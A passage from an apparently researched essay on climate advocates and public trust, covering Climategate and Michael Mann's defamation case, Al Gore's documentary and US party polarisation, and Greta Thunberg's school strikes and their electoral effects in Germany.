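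The speakers in these experiments had all either followed or broken their own advice about personal habits. The experiments didn't test speakers who ask only for new laws, or who make the product they warn about, as the heads of AI companies do, and who are open to a somewhat different charge of hypocrisy. Advocates also can't dismiss the charge by pointing to the accuser's motives. The philosopher Beck (2023) observes that this would work if only people who want to delay climate action made the accusation, but it has long been common in the wider debate.

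### The stolen emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and released more than a thousand emails from its Climatic Research Unit. The press called the affair Climategate. The most quoted email was written in 1999 by Phil Jones, who was running the unit when the emails were stolen. He said he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline".

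Mike was Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who, with colleagues, had published an early version of the "hockey stick" graph in *Nature*. The graph shows northern hemisphere temperatures staying fairly flat for centuries and then rising steeply after 1900. The decline was in tree-ring data. Since about 1960, some northern trees have grown as if the climate were cooling, although thermometers show it warming. In a graph for the cover of a report, Jones had hidden this mismatch by joining thermometer readings to a tree-ring curve. Many critics took "hide the decline" to mean that he had hidden a fall in the Earth's temperature.

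In 2005, before the theft, Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, demanded Mann's data and funding records. After the theft, Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's Republican attorney general, tried to obtain Mann's correspondence from the University of Virginia, where Mann had once worked. The state's supreme court stopped Cuccinelli in 2012.

The inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that Penn State University, where Mann then worked, and other bodies found he had not misused data. In Britain, a review led by the former civil servant Muir Russell found no reason to doubt the honesty or rigour of the East Anglia scientists. But it faulted them for not being open with people who asked for their data, and it called Jones's cover graph misleading because nothing on it explained the join. Those criticisms were fair, and the unit had given its opponents some grounds for their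 attacks.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, is the best-known study of Climategate's effect on the public. It compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in global warming and trust in scientists had both fallen. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists on global warming more than any other source.

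It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the emails. Between the two surveys the country went through a deep recession, a change of president, a drop in climate coverage and an unusually cold winter in the East. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered such explanations and still concluded that the emails had a significant effect. That is reasonable, because trust in scientists fell along with concern about the climate. A recession could make people care less about warming, but it gives them no obvious reason to think that climatologists are dishonest. The surveys can't, however, separate the effect of the campaign against Mann from that of the rest of the scandal.

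Keeping quiet about policy would not have protected the scientists much. They were accused of faking results, and Jones, who suffered as much from the affair as anyone, was not a campaigner. The experiments on Wilson and on the Warwick profiles measure what a scientist loses by speaking, but they can't measure the effect of an opponent publicly calling him a fraud for years.

### Mann goes to court

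In 2012 Rand Simberg compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children, and wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". His post appeared on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Mark Steyn, writing for the magazine *National Review*, cited Simberg's post and called Mann's research "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and both publishers for defamation.

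The defendants argued for years that the words were opinion, which the US Constitution protects. In 2019 the Supreme Court declined to stop the case, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought the lawsuit endangered the freedom to use harsh language in public debates. In February 2024 a jury in Washington found that Simberg and Steyn had made false statements. It awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn.

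Mann has since lost most of that victory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn climate scientist was awarded $1 million in a defamation case* (2025) reports that Judge Alfred Irving cut Steyn's penalty to $5,000. Irving also ordered Mann, under a law against suits meant to silence critics, to pay the other side's legal fees, about $530,000 to *National Review* and $477,000 to Simberg and the think tank. *National Review* later dropped its demand for fees, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge says climate scientist misled jury, orders penalty*.

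Irving also punished Mann for his conduct at the trial. Mann had claimed that the articles cost him research grants, and his lawyers showed the jury a chart that listed one loss as $9,713,924. Mann's side had corrected that figure to $112,000 before the trial, in documents that the jury never saw. In March 2025 the judge found that Mann had "knowingly participated in the falsehood". Mann wrote on X that neither he nor his lawyers had done anything wrong, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

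Mann asked the judge, Irving, to reconsider. Irving refused in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026), dated 22 January, and set the penalty at about $28,000. He wrote that Mann and his lawyers had never plausibly explained why they prepared a chart with the wrong figures when they could have used the right ones. The order is the latest ruling listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*. Mann said in 2025 that he was also appealing the cut in damages.

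The judge found that Mann had helped to mislead a jury about a grant budget, which has no bearing on the hockey stick graph. But Mann had gone to court to defend his reputation for honesty, after several inquiries had cleared him, and his critics can now cite the ruling against him.

### Trust in climate scientists since then

The emails may have damaged trust in the field, but they didn't destroy it. A 2024 research review, summarised in Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, found that most people worldwide consider climate scientists trustworthy and that confidence in climate science has recently risen in many regions. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found no country where average trust in scientists in general was low.

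People trust climate scientists somewhat less than scientists in general. The share who trust climate scientists ranges from 58% in North America to 84% in South Asia, according to the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, and it varies with politics. Changemakr Asia, a news site, reports that people trusted climate scientists less than other scientists in all but six of the countries studied. Advocacy could have caused that gap, but so could attacks like the one on Mann or the political fight over climate change. Germany is one of the six exceptions even though most Germans in Cologna's earlier survey expected climate scientists to be politically active, which is weak evidence against blaming advocacy alone.

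High average trust is only partly reassuring, because a distrustful minority can have a large influence if it includes people in power. Cologna and her co-authors make this point about scientists worldwide. In the United States, for example, more than half of the state attorneys general have called for the federal body that trains judges to withdraw the climate science section of its reference manual, which cites Mann's work.

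## Al Gore: a party politician as the face of climate change

Republicans trusted fictional academics less when Alabrese and colleagues gave them a Democratic leaning. Al Gore's party was already well known. He had been a Democratic vice president and his party's candidate for president, and most Americans knew him as a politician long before they connected him with global warming.

Gore had worked on climate change for longer than almost any other politician. As a young congressman he helped hold hearings on it in the early 1980s. In 1992 he published a book about the environment, and President George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man" in that year's election campaign. In December 1997 he flew to Kyoto to push for a treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions. After he lost the 2000 election, he toured with a slide show about the climate. Laurie David, a film producer who saw it,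 persuaded him to turn it into a documentary.

*An Inconvenient Truth* opened across the United States in June 2006 and won an Academy Award. In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the UN's climate panel. The film's message was less partisan than its presenter. Gore joked about the election he had lost, but he spent most of the film on evidence that the climate was changing. The only specific suggestions, such as driving less and changing a light bulb, appeared during the credits.

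### What the film changed, and for how long

*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) describes two studies, one of cinema-goers and one of students. After seeing the film, viewers knew more about the causes of warming, worried more about the environment and were more willing to cut their own emissions. But the students' willingness didn't necessarily lead them to act in the following month. In a British study described in The Conversation's *Ten years on*, people who saw selected clips felt more able and more motivated to change how they lived.

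Feelings of this kind can fade quickly. Howell, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, surveyed British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, three times. Their concern and motivation rose at first, but the increase had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks after they saw the film. Some had changed their habits, however. Before seeing the film, these viewers were already far more worried about the climate than the general public, as Gore's paying audience probably was.

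In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects, such as wind farms or new forests, that are meant to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. He obtained records of 12,902 offsets sold by Carbonfund, a non-profit, between March 2006 and March 2008, including each buyer's zip code. Using a list of the 1,389 zip codes where a cinema showed the film, he compared purchases within ten miles of a showing with purchases further away. The more distant places serve as the comparison group, like the neighbouring region in the hydrologist example.

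In June and July 2006, purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release and did so again after the film left cinemas, so the rise is unlikely to be a coincidence. The effect was close to zero by October. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, so a lasting change in behaviour would have produced a second rise in the summer of 2007, when the first offsets expired. Jacobsen found none, though Carbonfund hadn't specifically reminded its customers that their year was up.

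The amounts were tiny. Jacobsen attributes 182 extra Carbonfund purchases, worth about $16,000, to the film. If every other seller in the country had seen the same proportional increase, the extra offsets would have matched the yearly emissions of about 5,500 of the country's more than 100 million households.

He also checked whether the film had less effect in conservative areas, where fewer cinemas showed it. If anything it had more effect there, but the difference could be due to chance. This is only slight evidence against the idea that Gore repelled conservatives, because the people who bought tickets and offsets in a conservative town may have been its Democrats.

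National opinion moved by more than ticket sales can explain. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July, an increase of about 20 million adults. The film had taken roughly $20 million by the end of July, which at an average ticket price of about $6.50 means some three million viewers. If the film caused much of the rise, most of the people it persuaded must have read about it or seen Gore on television without buying a ticket. The increase in concern didn't last. The share who told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters.

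### The case that Gore deepened the party divide

If most people met Gore through the news, what they saw there matters more than what he said in the cinema. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters grew sceptical of climate science partly in reaction to Democratic politicians. Gore is their most conspicuous example. In a 2017 article for The Conversation, they reported how much of the coverage of climate change featured him:

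| Outlets | Share of climate stories featuring Gore, 2006 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| ABC, CBS and NBC | 16% | 23% |
| Highest-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

Jim Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma and a leading climate denier, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and in 1% of them in 2007.

Merkley and Stecula attribute the reaction among Republican voters to out-party cues. Democrats spoke about the climate often and consistently. Republican politicians spoke about it less, and their messages had no clear direction until Barack Obama became president in 2009. Republican voters therefore got their clearest signal from Democrats, and how strongly they react to it depends on how much they dislike the Democratic Party. In a 2023 Gallup survey cited in Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views*, 95% of Republicans had an unfavourable view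 of that party, so out-party cues may have an even stronger effect now than in Gore's time.

To test the idea, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate scepticism, with quarterly values from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly version going back to 1986. They then used software to measure what share of news coverage contained cues from each party, and the direction of those cues. Finally, they examined whether scepticism among Republicans rose and fell with those shares.

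They found that party cues, especially those from Democrats, went with changes in scepticism, both in the public as a whole and among Republicans.

Gore can account for only part of this link. Even in 2007, fewer than a quarter of the networks' climate stories and fewer than a fifth of the newspapers' featured him. Reporters who couldn't quote him would often have quoted another Democrat.

The link may not be entirely causal. Democrats talk about the climate most when they are trying to pass a law, and a serious proposal to make energy more expensive could turn Republicans against climate science no matter who made it. Merkley and Stecula therefore added a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They concluded from the polls and the experiment that cues from the opposing party are an important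 influence on climate scepticism. Other researchers have run experiments with conservative speakers.

The experiment makes a causal link more likely, but it can't show how large the effect was outside the survey. Fox viewers in 2007 heard about Gore repeatedly, and the effects could have added up or quickly worn off.

Gore seems to have seen the problem. In 2008 his advocacy group paid for a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, sat on a sofa beside the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and agreed with her that the country had to act on climate change. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years.

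Opponents also found it convenient to have one familiar person to attack. In early 2007 many sceptics were delighted to learn that Gore's house in Tennessee used 20 times as much electricity and gas as the national average (Easterbrook, 2007, *Al Gore's Outsourcing Solution*). After a snowstorm in Washington, Inhofe's family built an igloo and named it "Al Gore's New Home" (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). The experiments with frugal and extravagant researchers suggest that the attack on the house could have slightly reduced support for Gore's policies.

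### Party leaders, Kyoto and paid-for doubt

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) reach a more positive conclusion about Gore's film in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how worried Americans were about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Their method, which the political scientist James Stimson devised, tracks changes in the answers to each question and merges those trends, so polls with different wording can contribute to one series. They then compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, press coverage, cues from politicians, advocacy and the state of the economy.

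Politicians' cues and the economy had the largest effects. Press coverage mattered too, but it largely followed those two. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none, which is hard to reconcile with the drought of 1988.

Brulle and Jenkins (2012) wrote in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a summary for general readers, that most advocacy made little difference to public concern, but that Gore's film was an exception. The film and its prizes boosted concern "strongly, though briefly" over the following year. Concern then declined as Republicans began to question the seriousness of climate change in 2007, and plummeted when they fought a Senate climate bill in the second half of 2009.

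The finding about the film is less certain than the one about politicians. Brulle's team measured the film's influence by how often the *New York Times* mentioned it, according to Scientific American. Those mentions would have peaked when climate change was in the news for other reasons. A British government review of the economic costs of warming came out in October 2006 and a major report by the UN panel in February 2007, and both may have added to public concern.

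The parties had already split before *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, so the film can't have caused the split. Guber describes how far apart they had moved. In 1990 the House passed a major extension of the Clean Air Act by 401 votes to 25, and Inhofe was one of its sponsors. Between 1990 and 1997 conservatives fought the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, attacking both the science and the likely cost. By 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. Gore himself could still have contributed to the split, since he was vice president during the Kyoto talks and the treaty's best-known American supporter.

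Another, older explanation doesn't depend on any individual. Guber quotes two sociologists, Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale, who warned in 1974 that bipartisan enthusiasm for environmental laws wouldn't last, because business would not willingly accept the costs and regulation. On this view, Republicans would have turned against climate policy whoever promoted it, because they were the party more hostile to regulation.

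Some businesses paid to speed this up. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a review of the research, traces organised denial to conservative groups and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped found the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science and lobbied against Kyoto. A plan drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, and soon leaked, defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) describes the campaigns against climate science as well funded and argues that such misinformation can distort voting and policy as well as beliefs.

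Merkley and Stecula think people overrate this explanation. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California, they criticized what they call the "Merchants of Doubt" account, after the 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They have some evidence, since only a small fraction of the Republican messages in the coverage they studied explicitly denied the scientific consensus.

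However, how often a message appears is a poor guide to how well it persuades. One objection, printed in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* about their essay, is that a confident performer with a good story will always beat a nervous scientist full of caveats. They also counted coverage from national newspapers and television but not talk radio, where Republican voters heard a good deal about the climate. And industry could have worked indirectly, by winning over Republican politicians whose hostile cues then persuaded voters. In that case, some of the apparent influence of party leaders came from industry.

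### Whether the two findings conflict

Brulle's team found that Gore's film raised concern, and Merkley and Stecula found evidence that Democratic cues raised scepticism among Republicans. Both can be true, because Brulle's index is a national average. Suppose Democrats are 35% of the public, independents 35% and Republicans 30%, and a film raises concern by 10 points among Democrats and 5 among independents but lowers it by 5 among Republicans. National concern rises by 3.5 + 1.75 − 1.5 = 3.75 points, which a campaigner looking only at the average would call a success, but the gap between the parties widens by 15 points.

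The two teams disagree about what Republican politicians were doing in 2007. Brulle and Jenkins describe a "drum-beat of agitation" against climate concern that year, while Merkley and Stecula say that Republican messages were few and mixed until Obama took office. This matters for Gore because, if Republican leaders were already attacking, Republican voters could have been following them rather than reacting against Gore's side. The two accounts may differ partly because politicians can say a lot that national news outlets don't report.

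Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that Fox barely covered the climate until 2007, and then ran "hoax" stories in which Gore, the United Nations and self-serving scientists conspired to expand government. Gore's 57% share of Fox's climate stories therefore partly reflects how often Fox attacked him. Viewers who became more sceptical after such a story were responding at least as much to Fox as to Gore. Without him, Fox would probably have attacked another Democrat, though few were as well known.

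Neither study isolates Gore's effect, because one covers Democratic politicians in general and the other counts newspaper references to a film. Most likely, he raised concern for about a year, mostly among people who didn't mind hearing from a Democrat, and made some Republicans more hostile. That hostility added to a division that began before the film and had larger causes, above all the conflict over regulation and the behaviour of Republican leaders after 2008.

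### What the party divide cost

The first big test came in 2009, when Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. In June the House narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a falling limit on emissions and let companies trade emission permits. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. The Senate needed 60 votes to end debate. One Republican senator, Lindsey Graham, helped draft a Senate version but withdrew in April 2010, and in July the Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote.

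Party division clearly hurt the bill, since a few Republican votes would have made up for some of the reluctant Democrats. But many of those Democrats came from states that depended on coal or oil, and unemployment was close to 10%, so the bill might have failed even in a less divided country. Gore's share of the blame is smaller still, because his support for climate action hadn't yet made the idea unacceptable to Republican leaders. In 2008, two years after his film, the party nominated John McCain, who campaigned for cap-and-trade.

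Division among voters made the later hostility easier to sustain. Merkley and Stecula write in their Breakthrough essay that few congressional seats are still competitive, so Republican politicians can vote against most climate measures with little electoral risk, even when most Americans disagree. They have more to fear from their own party's voters, who choose the candidates.

Democrats eventually passed a climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without a Republican vote in either chamber. It got through the Senate on the vice president's casting vote. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is largely restricted to taxes and spending, so the law mostly subsidised clean energy, whereas the 2009 bill would have capped emissions. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and another casting vote, to repeal much of it. Their law ended the tax credits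 for electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar power, but kept most of the support for nuclear power and energy storage.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which 89 senators supported, are still in force. Two laws are too few for a statistical comparison, but party division weakened the later one by limiting what Democrats could put into it and leaving the next Republican majority little reason to defend it. Many of the new factories were in Republican districts, which may help explain why the repeal was only partial.

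Guber cites research that describes the Republicans as an "anomaly" among conservative parties in rich countries for rejecting climate science. Britain is a useful comparison because it had the same film and presenter. In 2007 the government sent *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools in England. A parent sued, and a judge found nine errors in the film but let schools show it with guidance notes. Few British viewers had reason to care which American party Gore belonged to, and the film did not split the British parties. The Conservatives, then in opposition, had already called for a climate law, and in 2008 only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act, which made emissions targets legally binding.

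The Act outlasted fourteen years of Conservative prime ministers, whereas Australia's carbon price, which a Labor government introduced in 2012 against fierce conservative opposition, lasted two years. This fits the view that laws survive better when both main parties accept them. It is weaker evidence that consensus reduces emissions. British emissions fell partly because power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s for commercial reasons, and a similar switch reduced American emissions after 2005 without any agreement in Congress. Party consensus can also end. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, seventeen years after they had helped to pass it.

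## Greta Thunberg and the school strikes

Greta Thunberg belonged to no party and was too young to vote, whereas Gore's listeners knew his party before he said anything about the climate. She began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018. She struck every school day for the three weeks before Sweden's general election, and on Fridays afterwards. The movement that copied her took the name Fridays for Future.

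### From one pupil to mass strikes

Thunberg's fame began with the traditional press. Swedish reporters covered her first strike, and the online movement grew only afterwards, according to *The “Greta Effect” on Social Media* (2024), a review of 63 studies.

The movement became especially strong in Germany, where about 50,000 people had joined protests in some 50 places by late January 2019. An estimated 300,000 Germans marched on 15 March, the first global strike day. German turnout peaked later that year at up to 1.4 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*. The movement counts more than 10 million strikers worldwide.

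Thunberg ran very few of the strikes herself. She gave speeches and joined marches, while pupils elsewhere called their own strikes. *Global Networks, Local Protests* (Böken, 2023) tested whether the strikes spread through social media ties between places in Europe. It used the weather, which makes some protests smaller for reasons unrelated to politics, to separate the influence of one place on another from their shared interest in the climate. A week of protests in one place led on average to protests in 0.28 others. At that rate, four weeks of strikes in one town would have set off strikes in about one other. Thunberg provided the idea and the example, but once the strikes were under way they could spread without her.

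### A speaker with no credentials

Other well-known climate advocates had something that made people listen. The review of the "Greta effect" mentions Michael Mann's scientific authority, Bill Gates's money and Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's mandate from voters. Thunberg had none of these, and she made no claim to expertise. When a committee of the US House of Representatives invited her to testify in September 2019, she submitted a report by the UN's climate panel instead of a statement and said, "I want you to listen to the scientists."

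This protected her from the trouble Hansen had with his colleagues. She announced no findings of her own, so scientists couldn't accuse her of overstating them, and she usually declined to say which policies governments should adopt. Her demand was less neutral than it sounds, though, because scientists can say how quickly emissions must fall to keep warming below a given level, but not who should bear the cost. Thunberg was making a moral judgement when she told leaders they were betraying her generation.

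She was also hard to accuse of hypocrisy, which greatly reduced a fictional researcher's credibility in experiments by Attari and colleagues. She had given up flying and crossed the Atlantic to New York in a racing yacht. Critics could only object that crew members would fly over to bring the boat home.

### The "Greta Thunberg effect"

The best-known study of her influence, *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew et al., 2021), surveyed 1,303 American adults in November 2019, two months after her angry speech to world leaders at the United Nations. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), respondents rated their familiarity with her at an average of only 2.33. They also said how likely they were to take 13 actions on global warming, such as attending a rally or voting for a candidate because of the issue, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

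People who were more familiar with Thunberg were more willing to act. After adjusting for age and ideology, willingness was 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale for each step up in familiarity. Someone extremely familiar with her therefore scored about 0.6 points higher than someone who had never heard of her, which is half the typical spread in people's answers. The correlation without these adjustments was 0.28, so familiarity could account for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

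The researchers suspected that Thunberg's story makes people believe in joint action, because one child began alone and millions followed. People who were more familiar with Thunberg were more likely to think that people like themselves could influence governments and companies by working together. Statistically, this belief accounted for 47% of the link between familiarity with her and willingness to act.

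Age made no difference, which surprised the researchers, although they surveyed no one under 18. Ideology did make a difference: each step up in familiarity went with about 0.25 points more willingness for a fairly liberal respondent, but about 0.03 for a fairly conservative one. Both figures include the part of the link that ran through belief in joint action and the part that did not.

None of this shows that Thunberg changed anyone, since people who already cared about the climate were the most likely to know of her. To address this, the researchers also adjusted for people's general support for climate activists, which reduced the association from 0.15 to 0.10. The adjustment doesn't settle the question, because people who support activists equally can still differ in how keen they are to join them.

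"The Greta Thunberg Effect" makes a weak argument against reverse causation. Its model explained 48% of the variation in willingness to act, while a reversed model, in which willingness leads people to learn about Thunberg, explained only 9% of the variation in familiarity. But the two models explain different things, and most of the 48% comes from ideology and belief in joint action, which are closely tied to willingness whether or not anybody has heard of Thunberg. The paper's model also fitted the data better than the reversed one, but people answered all the questions at the same time, so a better fit can't establish which came first.

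The researchers acknowledged in The Conversation that this type of study "can't prove cause and effect" and that influence might run in both directions at once. Some reports left out this caveat. Yale Scientific, a student magazine, stated that familiarity with Thunberg "induces" a sense of efficacy.

### What the strikes did to German elections

The evidence about the strikes is much better than the evidence about Thunberg, because strikes varied from place to place. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, collected the dates and locations of 3,906 German protests in 2019. Most had no reliable crowd count, so the researchers used mobile phone data to find unusual flows of people from each county to places holding a protest. They then compared how much the Green Party's vote had changed in each county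 since the previous election of the same kind.

The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher. The researchers found no sign that these counties had been moving towards the Greens before the strikes, so the gain does not seem to come from young people striking more in places that were turning green anyway. They also used rain to test the effect. Wet weather on 15 March 2019 kept some pupils at home whatever their parents' politics, and fewer people in the wetter counties joined later protests. The Greens also gained less there. The effect estimated from rainfall was 0.43 points, with a margin of error reaching almost down to zero. A simpler calculation gave 2.3 points with a range that included zero, so the rain is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

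The strikes seem to have won votes for the Greens mainly through parents. In a daily poll covering about 76,000 people, respondents with children under 18 became more likely to switch to the Greens as local participation grew, by 0.46 points per standard deviation, while those without children did not. Local newspapers printed more about the climate where protests were larger. Members of parliament posted more about it on Twitter when protest in their constituencies was high, and Green members responded more than twice as strongly as others. But people without children read the same newspapers and had the same members of parliament, so they should also have moved towards the Greens if coverage and tweets had won many votes.

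*Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany's 2019–2021 Elections*, a press release from the ifo Institute in Munich, where several of the study's authors worked, attributes to the strikes 0.45 of the 6.3 percentage points that the Greens gained, or about 7%. This may understate the movement's influence. The study compares counties, so it would miss any votes that Thunberg's UN speech, which was on television everywhere, won evenly across the country. The 7% therefore measures the effect of local participation, and the study does not estimate Thunberg's own effect.

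António Valentim, a political scientist, got a larger figure by a different method in *Environmental protests and political behaviour*. He compared changes in the Green vote between municipalities with and without strikes. The difference was 2 to 2.5 points, according to a summary by LSE (2025), and repeated strikes increased it. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), a digest by an organisation that finances climate protest, gives about half a point for each additional strike. The two German studies are compatible because one measures the effect of having any strikes and the other measures the effect of having more participants. But strikes were most common in cities, and if cities were moving towards the Greens faster than villages for other reasons, Valentim's estimate could include some of that shift.

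Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) report that strikes across Europe, not only in Germany, led to more web searches and news coverage about the climate, and to more votes for Green parties in the May 2019 European elections.

### Laws that followed the strikes

On 20 September 2019, as more than a million Germans marched, Angela Merkel's government agreed on a package of climate measures that included a price on carbon from heating and transport. Parliament passed a climate law that November. The Greens, who were in opposition nationally but shared power in many states, used their influence in the upper house to raise the starting price from €10 a tonne to €25.

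Germany's climate law was already planned before Thunberg's first strike in August 2018. Merkel's coalition had promised early that year to legislate on the 2030 climate targets during 2019, and Germany faced large payments under European Union rules if it missed them. The commission that planned the country's exit from coal had also begun work by then. The strikes more plausibly influenced the law's timing and the carbon price than the decision to have a law. Many protesters thought the package was far too weak.

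The strongest argument for giving the strikes more credit is the rise in public attention. Fabel and colleagues show that the share of Germans who named the environment among the country's most pressing problems rose from about 10% to almost 60% during 2019. Weather is a poor explanation for the rise, because climate concern had stayed around 4% from 2000 to 2018 despite the severe heat of 2003 and the drought of 2018. However, the review of the "Greta effect" dates the worldwide growth in public concern from 2016, two years before Thunberg began her strike outside parliament.

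In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. Luisa Neubauer, the strikes' best-known German organiser, was one of the young people who brought the cases. The government responded within weeks by moving its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. Clean Energy Wire says the movement had a major impact on the court. The movement supplied plaintiffs, but there's no direct evidence that its marches swayed the judges, who based their ruling on the constitution's protection of freedom and of future generations. The government's quick response is easier to link to the movement, because an election was five months away and the Greens were high in the polls. Clean Energy Wire reported that Olaf Scholz, who won that election, thanked the strikers for helping to put climate protection "at the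 top of the agenda", but his praise is weak evidence because he was asking for votes at the time.

Ursula von der Leyen promised a European Green Deal in July 2019, when she needed votes from several parties to become president of the European Commission. Green parties had just done well in the European elections, partly because of the strikes, if Hussain and colleagues are right. But in November 2018, when the strikes were still small, the Commission had already proposed climate neutrality by 2050. In March 2020, Thunberg told members of the European Parliament that the resulting law amounted to surrender.

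### Hostility and division

Donald Trump told Thunberg to work on her anger after *Time* magazine named her person of the year in 2019, and the broadcaster Piers Morgan mocked her on British television. Many of the attacks in the studies the review covers were about her sex, age or autism. Admirers who called her Greta felt close to her, while critics used her first name to present her as a naive child.

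It is harder to say whether she pushed conservatives away from climate action. In the American survey, conservatives who knew more about her were no less willing to act than those who knew less, which counts against a strong backlash. But the survey is weak evidence about harm, as it is about benefit, because conservatives who had heard a lot about her probably followed the news more closely, and that could have hidden a negative reaction. The survey was also conducted only once, so it couldn't track opinion as her coverage rose and fell, the way Merkley and Stecula did for Democratic politicians.

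In Germany, local strikes moved votes from the other main parties to the Greens, with little effect on turnout, and Green politicians took up the subject of climate change most eagerly. This happened even though Fridays for Future endorsed no party, and Neubauer and Thunberg met Merkel, a Christian Democrat. A movement can stay formally neutral and still help one party, which gives the others a reason to see it as an opponent.

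### Gaza and other causes

The strikes had lost momentum well before Thunberg became known for anything else. The pandemic stopped mass marches in the spring of 2020. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the German Greens, now in government, disappointed activists by allowing a village to be demolished for a coal mine. Another group, Last Generation, took over the headlines by gluing its members to roads. In mid-2023, The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future*, an assessment by political researchers, asked whether the movement had outlived its relevance.

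In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began bombing Gaza, Thunberg posted a photograph of herself with a "Stand with Gaza" sign. The German branch of Fridays for Future publicly distanced itself from her. At a climate march in Amsterdam that November, a man took the microphone from her and said he had come for the climate. Israeli forces detained her on boats bound for Gaza in June and October 2025. That December, British police arrested her for holding a placard supporting prisoners from Palestine Action, a group banned under terrorism law. Some German politicians have called her antisemitic. She replies that opposing the bombing of civilians and supporting freedom for Palestinians is not antisemitism, according to *「環保少女」通貝里現況如何？*, a digest of British reporting in the Hong Kong newspaper am730.

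Thunberg still campaigns on climate. In November 2026 she attended the COP31 summit in Turkey, her first UN climate conference since 2021. The same week, a documentary clip showed her bursting into laughter on hearing that Fridays for Future was demonstrating in Berlin. "They still do that?" she asked. The filmmaker, Hubertus Koch, said people had taken the clip out of context. According to him, she had concluded that registered marches and meetings with leaders changed nothing, and had moved on to civil disobedience and lawsuits (taz, *Video-Clip aus Doku-Film*).

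The clip did the movement some harm. The conservative writer Jan Fleischhauer asked why Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, should bother travelling to the summit if Thunberg herself found climate marches so funny. Neubauer, who was at the summit, had to answer questions about the clip. In Ireland, McRedmond (2026), in *Greta Thunberg looks more and more like an ideologue*, took Thunberg's changing causes as a sign that she was looking for an ideology. But German protests went ahead in about 70 places that Friday, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Aufregung über Video*. The German movement could carry on partly because it had its own organisers and its own public face in Neubauer.

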